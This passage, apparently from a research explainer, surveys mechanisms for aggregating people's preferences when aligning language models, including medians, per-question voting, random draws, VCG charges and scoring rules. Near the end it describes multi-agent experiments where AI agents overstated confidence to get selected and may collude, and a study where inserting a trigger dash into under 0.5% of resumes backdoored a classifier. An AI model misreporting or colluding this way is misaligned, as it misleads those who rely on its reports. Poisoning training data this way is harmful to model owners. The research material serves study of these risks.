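The first part comes from using medians instead of averages and shrinks as the number of participants grows. The second comes from estimation errors and increases with the number of participants. With 50 features and 1,000 participants, the first part is about 0.22, but reducing the second to 0.1 would take five billion comparisons per person. The multiplication by k is probably an artefact of the proof, since a median never moves further than the report that moved most.

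A deeper problem is that the preprint's proof relies on medians approaching averages as the number of participants grows, which happens only if the distribution of weights is roughly symmetric. Suppose 60% of participants mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% value it highly, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so using the feature as much as possible would maximize welfare. But the median is −0.1, so the algorithm uses it as little as possible, however many people take part. The poorer college applicants who needed to hear about a grant would also lose under this method.

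Kleine Buening and colleagues' preprint is purely theoretical, and there appears to be no published test of the algorithm on a real language model. A developer with only a few examples per person might do better to ask people directly whether they want more or less of each feature. Direct answers remove the estimation errors, and if the features are independent, nobody gains by lying. But people may find it harder to say how warm a chatbot should be than to choose between two replies.

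## Put each question to a vote, or follow one participant drawn at random

Taking the median of people's weights can reward lying when features trade off against each other. Ana got the cold reply she wanted by pretending not to care about warmth. The developer could instead ask Ana, Ben and Carla to vote between the cold reply and the balanced one. Ana and Carla prefer the cold reply, so it wins by two votes to one, and Ana has no reason to lie. But her lie produced the same result, and the group's total is again 1.2 instead of 1.5, because the vote doesn't measure how much more the choice matters to Ben.

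Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such votes remain strategyproof when a model must answer many questions, and that following a participant drawn at random is also strategyproof. Both proofs rely on a way of summarizing what a model does for everyone it affects.

### One vector for everyone's welfare

Suppose a model faces many questions, each with two possible replies, and participants give weights to features such as detail and warmth, as before. For a question z, write d for the first reply's features minus the second's, and p for the chance that the model gives the first reply. The model's impact vector is

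ψ = average over questions of (p_z − 1/2) · d_z

where questions that users ask more often count for more. To find a participant's welfare, multiply each of their weights by the matching entry of ψ and add the results. Zero means that the model serves them no better than one that picks replies at random.

For example, suppose users ask two questions equally often. The first question is the choice between the cold reply and the balanced one, with a difference of (1/4, −1/2). In the second question, the first reply is half a point warmer than the other and equally detailed, so the difference is (0, 1/2). A model that always gives the cold reply to the first question and the warmer reply to the second has an impact vector of (1/16, 0). Ben's weights are 0.2 and 1, so his welfare is 0.0125. This equals the average of his loss of 0.225 on the first question and his gain of 0.25 on the second.

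If two models have the same impact vector, each participant fares equally well on average under either one, even if the models answer individual questions differently. Welfare is also linear in the vector, so if a model's vector is halfway between those of two others, each participant's welfare under it is the average of their welfare under the other two.

According to the earlier result about menus, a scheme is strategyproof exactly when each participant gets their favourite from a menu that depends only on the others' reports. Here each menu is a set of possible impact vectors. The result doesn't show how to build the menus, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found two rules with such menus.

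### Voting on each question

When each question is put to a vote, a participant's report counts only as a vote for one reply or the other. A participant who slightly prefers a reply has the same vote as one who strongly prefers it, so overstating a preference has no effect. The developer can follow the majority, require a larger share, or have the model give each reply in proportion to its votes. The only condition for strategyproofness is that an extra vote for a reply never makes the model less likely to give it.

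A participant's welfare is an average over questions, and their vote on one question doesn't affect any other. On each question, voting for the reply they like less can lower the chance of the reply they prefer but never raise it. So voting honestly on every question is best for them, whatever the others do. This guarantee covers only one participant misreporting at a time, so participants might still gain by trading votes.

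In the group of five that shares a chatbot, voting on each question can produce the same result as the median. Suppose the members all rank the prompts the same way by how much they call for an opinion, and the member at 0.25 wants opinions only on the top quarter. A majority vote on each prompt then yields opinions on exactly that quarter, because only two members want any beyond it. Unlike the median, the vote still works if the members rank the prompts differently, for instance because one wants opinions about films and another about politics.

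The developer can set a different threshold for each question, as long as the thresholds don't depend on the reports. A simple majority might decide the tone of a reply, while the model answers a risky request only if 90% of participants want it to.

Participants can't vote on every question a chatbot will be asked, so the developer has to estimate their weights from a limited number of choices and use them to predict how they would vote on the rest. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't address this estimation. With few choices to learn from, some of the predicted votes will be wrong, and a participant might misreport to correct them.

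### Drawing a participant

Under the second rule, the model does what one randomly drawn participant wants. The developer can draw once for the whole model or draw again for every question, and each participant's expected welfare is the same either way. A participant who is drawn gets what they reported, so a false report would only hurt them. If someone else is drawn, the false report changes nothing. The developer must fix everyone's chance of being drawn before seeing the reports, but participants don't need to know those chances.

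When people may hold any ranking, Gibbard's theorem on chance leaves few ways to remove the incentive to misreport besides following one participant drawn at random. Linear preferences exclude many rankings, so putting each question to a vote is also possible here.

For the five members, the draw produces a setting of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 or 0.85 with equal probability. The expected setting is 0.39, the same as the average of honest reports. The next table compares how far each member can expect the setting to be from their ideal point.

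| Ideal point | Random draw | Average of honest reports | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the five | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Nobody does better under the draw than under the average of honest reports. But the developer can't fix the setting at that average, 0.39, because that would mean averaging the reports, and the member at 0.65 would again claim to want 1. Even when all five exaggerate under averaging, the setting is 0.40 and the mean distance is only 0.29. On a single scale with single-peaked preferences, the median is the better choice unless the designer particularly wants to protect the minority. The two members who want a forthcoming chatbot do better under the draw than under the median.

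### Building the draw into a single model

The developer doesn't need five models and a lottery. If the members agree on which prompts most call for an opinion, one model can give opinions with these chances:

| Prompts, from most to least suited to an opinion | Members who want one | Chance that the model gives one |
|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 5 | 100% |
| Next 10% | 4 | 80% |
| Next 10% | 3 | 60% |
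| Next 40% | 2 | 40% |
| Next 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Last 15% | 0 | 0% |

This model gives an opinion on 39% of prompts overall. On average, the share of prompts on which it goes against a member's wishes equals that member's expected distance under the draw.

The developer works out how each participant would vote on each question, pools the votes, and trains the model on them as in RLHF. If the model then gives each reply with the probability that the fitted formula predicts, each participant fares on average as if the model copied a randomly chosen participant. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this holds even though a few feature weights usually can't reproduce the vote shares on every question. If the participants all vote the same way, a single model can only approach this result, because the formula never makes a choice certain.

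A fit of this kind can still go wrong on individual questions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues that when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can rank one reply above another even when every participant prefers the second. Better results on other questions make up for this in the average, but a user who asks that question is more likely to get the worse reply.

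Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization tends to make a model favor a few high-scoring replies and amplify majority views, which would end the guarantee against lying. The developer could instead train several models that represent different views and sample among them, which the researchers consider particularly valuable in creative work.

For other uses, unpredictability is a serious problem, because two people who ask the same question may get opposite answers. If one participant in a hundred wants the model to help with dangerous requests, about one such request in a hundred will succeed, and a user can keep asking until one does. Questions like these should go to a vote with a high threshold.

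### What the draw costs on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of human choices to estimate how much worse an equal-chance draw does than the best a developer could do knowing everyone's feature weights. They fitted each person's weights to that person's own choices.

| What people chose between | Data | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | About 400 choices per person, 5 features | 15.7% | 0.66 |
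| Answers from language models | 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices each, 15 features | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 19 people involved in a food charity, 45 choices each, 7 features | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Groups to save in trolley problems | People with 100 to 500 choices each, 20 features | 41.8% | 0.41 |

A loss of 26% means that the draw keeps 74% of the possible improvement over picking replies at random. The margin is the majority's share minus the minority's, so a margin of 0.66 means a split of 83 to 17. If every question had that split in favour of the better reply, the draw would choose the worse one 17% of the time and lose 34% of the possible improvement. The loss in the kidney data is less than half that because people agreed more on the questions where more was at stake.

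The trolley figure is the least reliable. In a sample of 200 people, the fitted weights predicted only about 60% of the choices the researchers had held back, so some of the apparent disagreement may be noise. All four tests also treat the fitted weights as people's true preferences, and nobody in them lies. They therefore measure how much is lost by drawing a participant at random, but not how much damage from lying the draw prevents. The researchers didn't test majority votes on each question.

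In theory, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, like the poorer college applicants who needed to hear about a grant. Neither rule lets them show how much they care. If they make up a tenth of the participants, the AI mentions the grant a tenth of the time under the random draw and never under a majority vote.

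When people's choices had little randomness, welfare varied less from person to person under the draw than under standard RLHF or the welfare-maximizing model. Some annotators of language model answers still did worse than they would have with random replies. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a scheme that guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. They don't show that this scheme is strategyproof, and like MaxMin-RLHF, it gives people a reason to overstate how badly the model serves them.

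### When preferences are not linear

The assumption of linear preferences has two parts. The first, which both rules require, is that a participant's welfare adds up across questions. This fails when preferences interact, as Ana's wishes about hedging and volunteered opinions did. Someone who dislikes political jokes but wants both parties treated alike may also gain by voting for jokes about one party if the other participants have already ensured jokes about the second party.

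The other part of the assumption is that people value each reply as a weighted sum of known features. The developer relies on this to infer votes on new questions and to build the draw into one model. The assumption can also cover some preferences for a moderate amount of a feature. Someone whose ideal warmth is b may lose (x − b)² from a reply with warmth x. The developer can express this as a weighted sum by adding squared warmth as a second feature, with a weight of 2b on warmth and −1 on its square.

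Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether squared features improved their predictions of choices they had held back. For kidneys, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%, close to the limit set by people's inconsistency. For food and trolley problems, it fell by one to two percentage points, probably because there were too few choices to estimate the extra weights. For language model answers, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.3%, but the predicted probabilities became less accurate overall. A developer who ignored the squared features when they mattered would lose 0.9% to 4.0% of welfare.

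The test is reassuring about curved preferences for features the developer already measures, but it can't detect features that nobody recorded. The guarantees apply only to the part of people's preferences that the features capture. Halpern and colleagues call the model with fixed features an analytically convenient special case, since developers often train the features along with the weights. Participants' answers could then change the features, an influence the theorems don't cover.

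### Weighting groups by their size

When a prompt has three or more possible replies, a developer who wants to draw a participant and give their favourite needs to know how many people favour each reply. Datasets that contain only pooled pairwise comparisons don't reveal this, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Suppose a population has three equal groups, which rank replies A, B and C as follows:

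- A, B, C
- B, A, C
- C, A, B

Suppose a third of people rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. These comparisons would be the same if two thirds of people ranked the replies A, B, C and the rest ranked them C, B, A. Following one participant drawn at random would give each reply a third of the time in the first population, but would never give B in the second.

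Kim and colleagues propose a rule called population-proportional alignment, which works with pooled comparisons. For each reply, the developer looks at its comparison with each rival and takes the lowest share of people who prefer it, which is 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C. People would choose their favourite reply in every comparison, so the share of people whose favourite is a given reply cannot exceed its lowest share. The model then gives the replies in proportion to these lowest shares, so A appears half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each.

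Lying can still benefit a group under this rule. If the group that likes B best falsely claims to prefer C to A, A's lowest share drops to 1/3. All three replies are then equally likely, so the chance of B rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on what a group can achieve this way. If a group makes up a share w of the population, then after any lie its favourite reply appears with a probability of at most

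(w + 1) / 2

The limit is 2/3 for a group that makes up a third of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, it is 50.5%, which gives little protection. A tighter limit is u / (u + 1 − w), where u is the lowest share for the group's favourite. In the example, this limit equals 1/3, exactly the share obtained by lying.

The limit applies to every false ranking, so it holds even if the group's members coordinate and know everyone else's answers. Putting their true favourite first is best for them whatever the others do, but to gain from misreporting the rest of their ranking, they need to know which rival they can weaken.

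The analysis assumes that each group cares only about how often its favourite appears. In the example, the lie also makes A less likely and C more likely. If the members whose favourite is B value it at 1 and C at 0, they lose by lying whenever they value A above 0.5. People with a good second choice therefore have less reason to lie than the analysis suggests.

A group can still gain by misreporting its preferences under a rule that uses chance. Nash learning from human feedback, another method that can mix replies, looks for a mixture that no other would beat in a majority comparison. Kim and colleagues describe three groups of almost equal size in which one group can make its favourite appear almost every time under this method by lying about its lower-ranked choices. Under population-proportional alignment, a group with a third of the population could never make its favourite appear more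 than two-thirds of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested these methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they drew 100,000 comparisons at a time. A group that lied raised the chance of its favourite film being chosen by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. Under a version of their own rule that slightly favours popular films, the gain was about 0.09 points. However, their rule chose less popular films than RLHF did. Without the adjustment for popularity, people preferred the chosen film to a random one about 60% of the time, compared with 78% under RLHF. The researchers also trained a three-billion-parameter language model, but didn't test lying on it.

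Pooled comparisons also limit how proportional any rule can be. With M possible replies, no method based on them can guarantee that every group's favourite appears with a probability of more than 2/M times the group's share. For 20 replies, that is a tenth of the share. A developer who can still choose what to ask should therefore ask people directly for their favourite reply. The developer can then follow one participant drawn at random, so no single participant can gain by lying.

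## Pay for or score truthful reports

When Ana, Ben and Carla vote between the two replies, nobody gains by lying, but they choose the cold reply, worth 1.2 to the group, over the balanced one, worth 1.5. Charging people for their influence can get them the better reply and still leave nobody a reason to lie. Economists call this method Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, or VCG, after the three researchers who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each participant states how much money each outcome is worth to them. The developer picks the outcome with the highest total and charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others.

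### A worked example

Suppose one unit of value is worth a dollar to each of the three.

| | Cold reply | Balanced reply | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Total | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0.15 |

The developer finds Ben's charge by repeating the calculation without him. Ana and Carla alone would get the cold reply, worth $1.05 to them together. Ben's report changes the result to the balanced reply, worth $0.90 to them, so he pays 15 cents. He still gains 30 cents, because the balanced reply is worth 45 cents more to him than the cold one. Ana and Carla pay nothing, since removing either of them wouldn't change the result.

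Ana slightly prefers the cold reply and could get it by claiming that the balanced one is worth nothing to her. But Ben and Carla would then get 45 cents of value instead of the 80 cents they would get without her. Ana would pay the 35-cent difference for a reply worth only 5 cents more to her.

In general, a participant's charge is

(the highest total the others could reach without them) − (the others' total from the chosen outcome)

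The participant can't affect the first term, so after paying, they do best when the developer maximizes their true value plus the others' reported values. An honest report makes the developer do that. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that participants may rank outcomes in any order, and here everyone prefers paying less to paying more.

### Groups that share a fine-tuned model

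*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts these charges to a model that several groups train together, such as departments of one company or hospitals in one city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider maximizes the sum of the groups' values, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose groups are not charged, and one of them sees some value even in the reply it likes least. If it understates that value, the trained model gives that reply less often and replies the group prefers more often. Sun and colleagues prove that such a group can always gain by lying, whatever the others report, unless it values all replies equally.

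The provider sets the charges by treating the penalty as the preference of one more participant who never lies. Reporting both size and preferences truthfully is then a dominant strategy for each group. For common penalties, any other charge that makes truthful reporting dominant differs only by a fee that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The method doesn't cover MaxMin-RLHF, because MaxMin-RLHF's objective isn't a sum.

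The provider only has estimates of what each group values. If the estimates are off by at most ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences. For seven people and errors of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.7, a tenth of the maximum value any model could have for the group.

Computing the charges takes an extra training run for each group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but may leave the provider owing some groups money. Reusing saved versions of the model from the main run needs no extra training, but those versions depend on the group's own report, so honesty is no longer strictly guaranteed to be optimal.

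The experiments tested the charges on Llama-2 7B with pairs of simulated groups, one wanting harmless replies and the other humour. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but the charges outweighed the benefit in every case. The theorem already implied this result, because the provider could find the exact best model in a fixed list of blended models. The more informative finding is that, before charges, such crude lies benefited a group when the provider used a real language model.

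### Advertisers who bid for influence

A developer usually can't find the best reply among all possible texts, and VCG can reward lying if the developer chooses a reply that isn't the best. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) introduces an auction called MOSAIC to solve this problem. Advertisers bid to influence a chatbot's reply, for instance so that advice on learning an instrument mentions their music school. The platform generates several candidate replies and picks one at random, favouring those that the advertisers value and that are likely under the original model. It calculates charges to match this random choice, so advertisers do best by reporting honestly even when there are few candidates.

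Suppose the original model considers two candidate replies equally likely, and the only advertiser values one at 1 and the other at 0. With the setting Soumalias and colleagues use in their tests, an honest bid raises the chance of the preferred reply from 50% to 73% and costs 0.11 on average. Claiming a value of 3 raises the chance to 95% but costs 0.50. After subtracting the payment, the advertiser gains an average of 0.62 from the honest bid and 0.45 from the false one.

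The tests covered 50 questions with 25 runs each, mainly with two simulated advertisers. With 20 candidates, the replies came close to the estimated optimum and used about as much computing as five ordinary replies. The tests didn't include advertisers who lied. An advertiser can't avoid harm by staying out, since the chatbot will still answer and may favour a rival.

Most later work that builds on these ideas is also about advertising. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) extends VCG to platforms with limited computing power. Two other papers change what the platform sells. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), the platform holds a separate auction for each segment of a reply, and in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026), it sells control over some of the model's internal units.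 *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) allows a bounded loss of welfare to keep bidding truthful as the model writes.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) is closer to the problem of public input because participants compare options rather than put a number on each one. However, it is about dividing resources, not training language models.

Researchers also train neural networks to set the charges. An and Du warn that training can miss the most profitable lies, so a rule may look truthful until a more thorough search finds them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG fails when AI agents report for people, because the agents' preferences can change with the prompt and the proof that VCG is truthful requires fixed preferences.

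### Weighting people by their accuracy

Billing people is complicated, so Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward honesty with influence. Labelers state how likely it is that one reply is better than another. After deploying the model, the developer observes which reply customers preferred and multiplies each labeler's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error)

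where α is a small constant. A labeler who believes the probability is q and reports r expects a squared error of q(1 − q) + (r − q)², which is lowest when r equals q. With a belief of 60%, the expected error is 0.24 for an honest report, 0.28 for a report of 80% and 0.40 for a report of 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lying. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan's follow-up, considers a rule that gives a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. A worker who thinks the probability is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting 60% and 0.6 for reporting 80%. Judging accuracy by agreement with the majority can also encourage lying, because workers can increase their weight by siding with the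 majority.

Under the squared-error rule, small differences in score compound over many rounds. With five labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. A labeler who correctly says 60% every time can then expect to end with about seven times the weight of one who has the same beliefs but always says 100%.

The guarantee assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about what the final model does. A labeler who cares about that could report honestly for months to build up weight, then lie on the question that matters to them.

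Hao and Duan also assume that each labeler's own preference is their best guess about what customers prefer, but members of a minority may know that theirs isn't. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users prefer replies that mention the grant for low-income students. A labeler who shares this preference and reports 95% has an expected squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.09 for one who reports 10%. After 100 rounds, the labeler who reports 10% can expect more than 9,000 times as much weight. The minority labeler could keep their weight by predicting the majority's choice, but then the developer wouldn't learn what the minority wants.

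The follow-up avoids this problem by covering only questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is idle. It also allows for errors in the developer's checks. If the checks are wrong in at most 5% of cases, the most profitable lie differs from the truthful report by no more than 0.05.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) applies a similar idea to preferences. The developer shows users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and gives more weight to data from users who pick the stronger model's answer. This probably filters out careless users, but it also discounts people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style.

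### Scoring people against their peers

When nobody can check the answers, the developer can compare participants' reports with one another. The simplest scheme pays people for matching a randomly chosen peer. A member of a 10% minority then gets paid 10% of the time for answering honestly and 90% of the time for giving the majority's answer.

Peer prediction treats dissenters better. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate language models, scoring each participant by how much their report helps predict the reports of others. The first driver to report an accident disagrees with everyone else, but their report helps predict what the others will soon say. The method works because the same facts influence everyone's reports, but tastes may have no such common cause. If Ana's preference for detail doesn't help predict Ben's, her report earns the same score whether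 or not it's true.

Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, suits opinions better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the payment methods for cases where nobody can immediately observe the truth. Participants give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. Answers that are more common than predicted earn more. In theory, people answer honestly because they take their own view as a sign that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than the average prediction. Members of a well-known minority have little reason to expect this. If 10% of people hold a view but the average prediction is 20%, the people who hold it lose by admitting to it.

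### When a false report also brings another benefit

A scoring rule can fail when participants care about something besides the score. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with teams of AI agents. For each of 200 web search tasks, six agents proposed material and stated how confident they were that it was relevant, and the system selected the two most confident agents. The researchers kept each agent's material and evidence fixed and changed only the payoffs described to it.

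When agents benefited from being selected, their stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with asking them again. Of the agents originally below the cutoff for selection, 95.8% claimed enough confidence to pass it. Adding a proper scoring rule cut the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still passed the cutoff.

The scoring rule fails near the cutoff because a small lie costs very little. Overstating confidence by d lowers the expected score by d², while being selected brings a fixed benefit b. If the score counts with weight η, the lie is profitable whenever

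b > η · d²

With b at 0.09 and η at 1, an agent gains by lying if it is less than 0.3 below the cutoff. Making the score count ten times as much reduces this distance to about 0.095, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

The platform can solve the problem by subtracting the benefit of selection from the agent's reward, so that only the score matters. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a tool that showed agents the expected payoff of each possible report. The share of agents that wrongly passed the cutoff fell from 75.3% with the score alone to 2.1% with the subtraction. Adding a VCG charge reduced it to 0.8%, but the agents then reproduced the honest selection in 85.5% of cases instead of 92.5%.

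To subtract the benefit, the platform has to know how large it is. In simulations where the platform's estimate was off by 5%, the selection matched the honest one only about 15% of the time, or 46.5% with the VCG charge. A developer who asks people how a chatbot should behave would find the benefit harder to estimate, because how much each person would benefit from a change depends on the preferences the developer is trying to learn.

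### Charging the public

VCG charges don't require the developer to know anyone's benefit in advance, but they are poorly suited to public input. Many people would object to paying for a say in how a chatbot discusses politics or religion. Charges also favour the rich. Suppose Ben is poor and would pay only a quarter as much as before for the same benefit. His preference for the balanced reply then counts for 11 cents against a combined 15 cents from Ana and Carla, so the cold reply wins even though everyone is honest. If he couldn't afford the charge at all, he might have to understate his preference to avoid it.

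The developer also has to decide what to do with the money it collects. Returning it to the participants in shares that depend on their reports would give them a new reason to lie.

Two participants can avoid the charges by colluding. If Ana and Carla both claim that the cold reply is worth $1 and the balanced one nothing, the cold reply wins. Removing either of them wouldn't change the result, so neither pays anything, and Ben loses 45 cents of value. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) adds that AI agents can learn to collude without communicating.

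Giving everyone the same number of voting credits avoids the problem of wealth. Under quadratic voting, one vote on a question uses one credit and three votes use nine, so people can show that they care strongly about something, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last. The poorer college applicants could then outvote a nearly indifferent majority on whether to mention the grant. Honesty isn't a dominant strategy, since the number of votes worth casting depends on how close the result is likely to be. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a proof that quadratic prices lead to efficient results under certain conditions, but also research that found them vulnerable to fake accounts and bribery.

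*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a related formula, quadratic funding, for public governance of AI agents. A project receives funding in proportion to the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A hundred people who give $1 each therefore secure as much funding for a project as one person who gives $10,000. Participants still need money to contribute, and a rich person could gain influence by splitting a contribution among several accounts.

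### Firms and hired annotators

Payments make more sense between organizations. Departments that share a fine-tuned model have to divide the bill anyway, and advertisers already put a price on influence.

If hired annotators answer questions with checkable answers, the developer can pay them by a proper scoring rule and check only a random sample of their reports. To keep the average incentive the same when checking one report in ten, the developer has to multiply the reward for each checked report by ten, which makes pay vary more. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the variance of payments was 15 times as high on search tasks, and 30 times as high on a database task, as when the platform checked everything.

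Questions of taste need a different kind of check. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference data usually has no true label, because annotators may legitimately disagree. It compares monitoring by experts with checks on whether annotators agree with themselves. Paying annotators for self-consistency doesn't penalize unusual tastes. A consistent liar would pass. But annotators who never use the model have little reason to lie about their tastes, so the developer mostly needs to make sure they read the replies before choosing.

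## Check for coordination and fake participants

A strategyproof rule protects against one participant who lies while everyone else's reports stay the same. But participants can also coordinate their reports, and one person can pose as several. Some rules withstand coordination but not fake participants, so a designer has to check for each separately.

Under the median, no set of members can all gain by agreeing to lie, because the rule is group-strategyproof. In the group of five that shares a chatbot, with ideal points of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85, the top two members can't raise the median above 0.25 by lying together. If the developer used the average, they could both report 1 and raise the setting from 0.39 to 0.49. Louis and colleagues prove that every strong Nash equilibrium under the median leads to the middle member's ideal point, so members who can coordinate freely should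 still end up there.

### Adding two fake participants

A fake participant is an extra account or respondent controlled by someone who already takes part. If the member at 0.65 creates two that both report 1, the median of the seven reports is 0.65, exactly what that member wants. The average would have moved only from 0.39 to 0.56.

Every two fake reports at the top of the scale move the median up by one place in the sorted list. How far the setting moves depends on where the next report lies, and in this group nobody's ideal lies between 0.25 and 0.65. In a group whose members nearly agree, with ideal points of 0.35, 0.38, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.45, two fakes move the median only from 0.39 to 0.41.

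| | Average | Median | Median with evenly spaced fixed votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group, honest reports | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Divided group plus two fakes | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Close group, honest reports | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Close group plus two fakes | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The last column uses Moulin's method of adding fixed votes, always one fewer than the number of reports. With seven reports, the fixed votes are at 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 6/7. They fill the gap in the middle of a divided group, so fake accounts can't push the setting across it in one jump. A designer who expects a divided group and some fake accounts should probably prefer this rule to the plain median.

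A few fake participants can change the result even in a large group. Suppose 501 people want a setting of 0.2 and 500 want 0.8. Two fakes who report 1 move the median from 0.2 to 0.8 and the average by 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, m fakes among n real participants can move the average by at most m/(n + m). The median has no such limit, although it stays within the range of the real reports if fakes are a minority.

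Fake participants can also distort a rule that follows one participant drawn at random. If one of the five members adds two fake accounts, their chance of deciding the setting rises from one in five to three in seven.

### Trading votes

Group-strategyproofness rules out lies from which all the liars gain, but it does not rule out lies that members pay one another to tell. If the member at 0.25 reports 0.65, the median rises to 0.65. That member loses 0.40, while the members at 0.65 and 0.85 gain 0.40 each, so those two could compensate the first member for the whole loss and still gain.

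Members can trade votes without money if they have several questions to settle. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla vote on two changes to their chatbot. Ana badly wants it to cite its sources (worth 3 to her) and mildly dislikes having it remember past conversations (worth −1). Ben values citations at −1 and memory at 3, and Carla dislikes both changes. If everyone votes honestly, each change gets one vote out of three and fails. If Ana and Ben each vote for the other's change, both pass, and each of them gains 2.

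The trade can be good or bad for the group. The three members together gain 2 if Carla loses 1 from each change, but they lose 2 if she loses 3 from each. Ana and Ben make the same deal either way, because they don't take Carla's losses into account.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a guarantee for voting question by question. It doesn't cover such trades, but it gives each trader a reason to cheat. Once Ben has voted for citations, Ana does better by voting against memory, which gets her 3 instead of 2. If Ben expects this, the deal fails. A secret ballot helps because neither trader can check how the other voted. Publishing every participant's answers under a recognizable name makes such deals much easier to enforce, and so does asking the same people again every few months.

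### How many people it takes to swing a vote

In a large group, two people who trade votes rarely change the result. Suppose 10,000 people vote between two replies and each is equally likely to pick either one. The standard deviation of the winning margin is then √10,000, or 100 votes. Ten fake votes raise the chance that their favourite wins from 50% to about 54%. A hundred raise it to 84%, and 300 make a win nearly certain.

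Lies by real voters follow the same pattern when there are more than two options. In *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008), Xia and Conitzer proved this for almost every common voting rule. If the number of conspirators grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, the chance that they can manipulate the result approaches zero. If it grows faster, the chance that they can elect any option they like approaches 100%. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012), Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz showed that the change between these two cases is gradual, so a few extra conspirators always help a little.

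Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, gives a more precise result. With n voters whose rankings are completely random, the chance that some coalition of up to B people could gain by lying is, up to a constant factor,

B / √n

until it levels off near 1. This holds for many common rules, including the Borda count, which pooled RLHF resembles. Making the least popular option win is much harder. With m options, the chance is of the order of (B/√n) raised to the power m − 1. For ten conspirators among 10,000 voters and four options, that is about 0.001 instead of 0.1, again ignoring constants.

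According to Mossel and colleagues, the square-root result requires a fixed number of options, a rule that treats all voters alike, and people who vote independently, with every ranking possible. Every option must also keep a real chance of winning as the group grows. That last condition fails if 55% of people prefer one reply to another. Among 10,000 people, the expected margin is then 1,000 votes, and the number of fakes needed to overturn it grows in proportion to the population. Independence is also doubtful, since people who read the same news or belong to the same organization tend to vote alike. The square root is a good guide to close contests, but it overstates what a small coalition can do about a settled majority.

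### Coordinated users of a learning system

Besides voting, a group of users can influence a model by agreeing to change the data it learns from. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) tested this on nearly 30,000 resumes from freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag each resume with the skills it showed. In one set of trials, some freelancers inserted an unusual dash after every 20th word and changed their resume's label to a chosen skill. Changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training resumes (under 0.5%) was enough to make the model reliably assign that skill to any resume with the dash.

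Freelancers who couldn't change labels needed more participants. They inserted the dash only into resumes that already had the chosen skill, and about 10% of those resumes, or between 1% and 5% of all the data, had to contain the dash. The model then added the skill to its list but did not consistently rank it first.

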